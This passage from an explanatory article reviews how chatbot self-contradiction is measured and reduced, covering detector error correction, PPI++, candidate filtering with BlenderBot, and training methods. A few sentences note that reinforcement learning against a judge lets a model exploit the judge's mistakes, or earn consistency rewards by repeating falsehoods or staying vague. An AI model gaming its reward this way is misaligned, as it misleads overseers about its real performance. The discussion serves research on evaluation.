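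For the older version of the chatbot, this gives (12.56 − 10) / (74 − 10), or 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models.

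The formula removes the bias but not the noise, so researchers would still need about 10,000 replies. They also have to estimate the detector's error rates from replies that people have labelled. With 500 replies labelled consistent, the estimate of a 10% false-alarm rate would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.64 increases that error to about two points in the corrected contradiction rate, which is as large as the improved chatbot's contradiction rate.

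When researchers compare two chatbots and use the same error rates for both, most of this error cancels out. But the detector's error rates may differ between the chatbots. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of chatbot A's consistent replies and 12% of chatbot B's, perhaps because B writes longer replies. If A's true rate of self-contradiction is 4% and B's is 2%, the measured rates are 12.6% and 13.2%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 4.0% and 5.1%. Both the measured and corrected rates wrongly rank B as worse, and the correction widens the gap between the two chatbots.

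Error rates seem to depend on the source of the text. When Sato and colleagues tested their detector on eight chatbots, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 80%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged which answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's.

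Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias but left an interval running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's error rates for every model in a comparison, with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models. A shared correction can mislead even when the rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, but the shared correction put Gemma about nine points behind when the models were practically tied.

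A method called PPI++ is usually safer. It starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample of the same chatbot's replies, then adjusts it using the detector's verdicts on a larger unlabelled set:

estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (detector's rate in the larger set − detector's rate in sample)

The weight depends on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the human labels. If the detector is useless, the weight is zero and the method uses only the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

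When contradictions are rare, however, the detector adds little. With a recall of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a true contradiction rate of 4%, Fiedler's formula gives a weight of about 0.22. Even unlimited detector verdicts would then reduce the number of human labels researchers need by only about a seventh. With GPT-5's error rates on short conversations, the reduction would be about a quarter.

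### Choosing among candidate replies

A detector can also make a chatbot more consistent without retraining. The chatbot writes several candidate replies and sends the one the detector scores as least contradictory. Nie and colleagues tried this with BlenderBot at the 76 points, mentioned earlier, where it had contradicted itself.

They generated the candidates with beam search, which looks for the ten most probable replies, and with sampling, which draws 40 replies partly at random. For comparison, they also drew 20 samples and chose one without the detector, keeping the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability. The table gives the share of chosen replies that the detector and the human verifiers labeled contradictory.

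| Method | Detector | At least two of three people | All three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 69.7% | 84.2% | 42.1% |
| Sampling | 42.1% | 69.7% | 44.7% |
| Most probable of 20 samples | 39.5% | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Beam search, detector chooses | 46.1% | 55.3% | 29.0% |
| Sampling, detector chooses | 2.6% | 39.5% | 13.2% |

With sampling, the detector's count of contradictions fell from 32 to two, while the human count fell from 53 to 30. Contradictions that all three people recognised fell more, from 34 to ten. The improvement is real, but the detector's figures greatly exaggerate it, and Nie and colleagues warn that they are "over-optimistically low".

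A reply can get a low contradiction score because it is consistent or because the detector missed a contradiction, so choosing the lowest score favours both kinds. Suppose 70 of 100 candidate replies are contradictory, and the detector has the same error rates as in the earlier examples. It passes 18 of the 70 contradictory replies and 27 of the 30 consistent ones. If the program picks at random from these 45, it sends a contradictory reply 40% of the time, even though the detector flagged none of them.

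The result is close to the 39.5% that people found, but the match is partly luck. The program picked the reply with the lowest score rather than a random one that had passed, and the detector flagged fewer of the original samples than these error rates imply.

Using the detector to choose replies also makes it much worse at judging the chatbot afterwards. Of the 30 chosen replies that at least two people called contradictory, the detector flagged no more than two, so its recall was at most 7%. Blender-Decode, one of the chatbots that Finch and colleagues studied, used a similar detector to choose its replies, so ranking it with that detector would make it look more consistent than it is.

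Some of the reduction in contradictions is possible without a detector. Keeping the most probable of 20 samples reduced them as much as applying the detector to beam search (both 55.3%). Beam search gave the detector little to choose from because the candidates were often slight rewordings of one another. If every candidate contradicts the conversation, even a perfect detector can't find a consistent one.

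The 76 points are also the most favorable test of the method, because BlenderBot had already contradicted itself at all of them. The main table in the 2020 preprint includes the 100 points without a marked contradiction as well. On this larger sample, the share of sampled replies that the detector flagged as contradictory fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human readers flagged fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%.

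Nie and colleagues explain that already consistent replies leave little to improve, but their figures suggest that some got worse. If both tables count the same votes, subtracting one from the other gives about six contradictions in the 100 additional replies before the detector chose and about 15 afterwards. With beam search, the number rose from about ten to 19. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't discuss the increase. One possible reason is that the lowest-scoring reply is sometimes an odd one that fits the conversation badly.

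In principle, false alarms matter less for filtering than for measurement, because when a detector wrongly rejects a reply, the chatbot only has to write another. Suppose a chatbot contradicts itself in 1% of replies, and a detector with GPT-5's error rates rejects the replies it flags. Only about a tenth of the rejected replies are contradictory. But if the chatbot replaces each rejected reply with a new one that also has a 1% chance of being contradictory, the overall rate still falls to about 0.2%.

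This calculation assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to contain a contradiction than any other reply. But when BlenderBot was resampled at points where it had contradicted itself once, about 70% of the new replies did so again.

### Training chatbots to be consistent

Training could prevent a model from generating contradictions. A language model normally learns by making the text in its training data more probable. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes a way to also make certain undesirable text less probable. To reduce contradictions, the researchers used labelled sentence pairs from Dialogue NLI, and the model learned to favour consistent continuations over contradictory ones.

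Before this training, the model often rated contradictions as more probable than consistent sentences. After the line "I do not like running though", it rated "I love running" as more probable than "I despise running". The researchers suspect this happened because contradictory sentences share so many words with what came before. The model rated a neutral sentence as more probable than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. Training raised this to 78%. When the model was given a full conversation, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. The training hardly affected the model's ability to predict ordinary dialogue.

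These results concern sentences that the researchers supplied. Nie and colleagues point out that they did not measure how often the trained model contradicted itself in its own replies. In *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2022) taught a chatbot to distinguish good examples from bad ones. They report that it avoided contradictions better than earlier methods did, according to both automatic measures and people.

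Another approach is to train the model on better examples. *ConsistentChat* (2025) provides about 15,000 artificial conversations designed to be consistent. Training on them doesn't require a detector, so the model can't learn to exploit a detector's mistakes.

Reinforcement learning does create that risk. The model writes its own replies, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this method to train language models to play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. Researchers use such simulated people to train and test other chatbots, but the simulations often drop their roles. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may seem cured after a few turns.

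The judge, a larger language model called Llama-3.1-70B, compared each utterance with the character's description without seeing the rest of the conversation. The reward was therefore for keeping to a persona and did not directly penalise self-contradiction. Abdulhai and colleagues measured self-consistency separately, but considered that measure less reliable. For two of their models, self-consistency scores rose in longer conversations even as the characters drifted from their descriptions, perhaps because a character that has drifted can still be consistent with its recent lines.

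To check the judge, the researchers asked 30 people to rate excerpts from conversations. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people on 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.55, while people agreed with one another on 73%, with a kappa of 0.30. The main text gives lower figures, but in both versions the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

That doesn't make the judge more accurate than a careful reader. If the researchers compared it with the consensus of several people, as their description suggests, they used a steadier standard than one person's opinion. High raw agreement is also easy to achieve when most utterances are consistent. When checking the chat partner's lines for self-contradiction, the judge agreed with people 94% of the time, but it rated at least 90% of those lines as consistent.

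The published examples include some doubtful verdicts. One simulated patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and attributes every success to luck. When Alex says he feels he is "on borrowed time" and that one wrong move could ruin everything, the judge marks this as inconsistent, on the grounds that Alex should doubt himself and not fear catastrophe. A therapist would probably see the two as closely related. A model trained on such verdicts may start to repeat its character description instead of acting like a person who fits it.

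Training worked very well according to the judge's scores. The table shows the average share of utterances that fitted the persona. Supervised fine-tuning here means imitating example conversations without a reward.

| Role | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

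The chat partner improved just as much by imitating examples, so only the student and the patient show a clear benefit from the reward. The scores also come from the same judge that supplied the reward, and this problem made BlenderBot's filtered replies look nearly perfect. Abdulhai and colleagues say that human ratings of the trained models support the improvement, so the gain is probably real, but it may be smaller than the judge's scores suggest.

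The researchers also looked for side effects. On a general test of following instructions, the trained model did about as well as the original. Another language model rated the simulated patients' conversations at only 50% for coherence and 40% for adaptivity. Without comparable ratings from before training, we can't tell whether the reward caused the low scores.

A reward for consistency can also discourage justified changes. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a character for changing its mind. *PAIR* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, separates consistency from correctness by constructing cases where they conflict. In one kind of case, the agent's next step, such as looking up the same information again, fits the conversation but achieves nothing. In another, the correct next step contradicts a mistake made earlier in the conversation.

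Rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with its earlier replies would favour repeating a false statement over correcting it. A detector that supplies such rewards therefore has to recognise open corrections reliably. The chatbot could also earn the reward by making fewer definite statements, since a vague reply gives it less to contradict later.

### Recognising a contradiction and avoiding one

Even a perfect detector helps only if the chatbot can act on what it finds. Language models often reject their own answers when asked to check them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, which answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but then said that "7+8=15" was false.

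The researchers measured consistency on several kinds of task by asking a model for an answer and then asking it to judge that answer. A model that always approved its own work would look perfectly consistent, so for some tasks they also requested deliberately wrong answers, which the model was supposed to reject. For others, they had the model choose between two texts in random order. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 76% on average, and Alpaca-30B, a weaker model, scored 60%.

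The task closest to dialogue consistency asked models to stay in character despite a conflicting request. For example, a model playing a gun control advocate had to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms, then say which of two characters was more likely to have written the text. GPT-4 picked the character it was supposed to be playing only 52% of the time. In many cases, it had apparently followed the request instead of the persona, then correctly judged the text to be out of character.

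The researchers then retrained Alpaca-30B on only the examples where its answer and its verdict agreed. This raised its consistency from 60% to 93% and improved its answers by 16% and its verdicts by 6.3%, without any human labels. A model's verdicts can thus be used to improve its answers, at least when the two disagree as often as they did here.

But agreement between writer and judge could improve without better writing, since a chatbot that judged its own contradictions acceptable would also narrow the gap between them. *RankAlign* (2025) reports that training the judge to agree with the writer reduced this gap by 31.8% on average, and worked better than training the writer to agree with the judge.

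Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, returned to training the writer. They argue that earlier methods confused whether an answer is correct with how common it is. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked for an example will almost always say helium. Their method corrects for this by comparing how probable an answer is when the model has to be right with how probable it is when the model has to be wrong:

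corrected score = log P(answer, when asked for a correct one) − log P(answer, when asked for an incorrect one)

They trained models so that this score, or a simpler version of it, ranked answers in the same order as the model's own verdicts. On programming problems, the chance that Gemma 4 scored a correct solution above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, compared with 85% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's accuracy as a judge did not fall.

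These results are about ranking answers that the researchers supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the model's own first choice of answer improved, which is what a chatbot user would notice. Their tasks also did not involve keeping track of a conversation.

### Where the bottleneck is

When Nie and colleagues published DECODE, poor detection was clearly limiting how consistent chatbots could be. BlenderBot's 40 samples often included a consistent reply, but the detector often failed to choose one, so a better detector should have helped. In the earlier example, where 70% of the candidates were contradictory, a detector with GPT-5's error rates would reduce the share of contradictory replies from 40% to about 25%.

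Other evidence suggests the larger problem is how models generate replies. The model in the unlikelihood study assigned higher probabilities to contradictory sentences because of how it predicted text, and GPT-4 could identify out-of-character writing it had just produced.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, found that models also abandon good answers without being given new information. When they repeatedly told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "think again" about mathematics questions, its accuracy fell from 41% to as low as 30%. When they only repeated the question, accuracy changed by less than three points. The earlier answer was still in the conversation, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o lost only two or three points in a similar test. This evidence is indirect, because openly changing an answer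 is not self-contradiction.

A third view is that chatbots contradict themselves mainly because they fail to use what they said earlier. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) describes training a model to recall relevant parts of the conversation before it replies, without a separate search system. The researchers report that this method outperformed earlier ones on several dialogue tests. That supports the idea that recall matters, though training a model to think before replying may also help in other ways.

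Memory can't explain every contradiction, since the stay-at-home mom contradicted herself in her very next reply. The effect of conversation length is also mixed. Before training, the simulated patients that Abdulhai and colleagues studied matched their descriptions less well in longer conversations, scoring 0.74 at 10 utterances and 0.57 at 60. The chat partners' scores rose over the same range, from 0.49 to 0.71.

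Researchers could test these explanations on the same set of contradictions. For each one, they could give the chatbot the conversation up to the contradictory reply, remind it of the statement it contradicted, and have it reply again. If the contradiction disappears, the chatbot had probably failed to recall the statement. If it persists, they could ask the chatbot whether its new reply is consistent. If the answer is yes, the chatbot has failed to detect the contradiction. If the answer is no, it can recognise the contradiction but still writes it.
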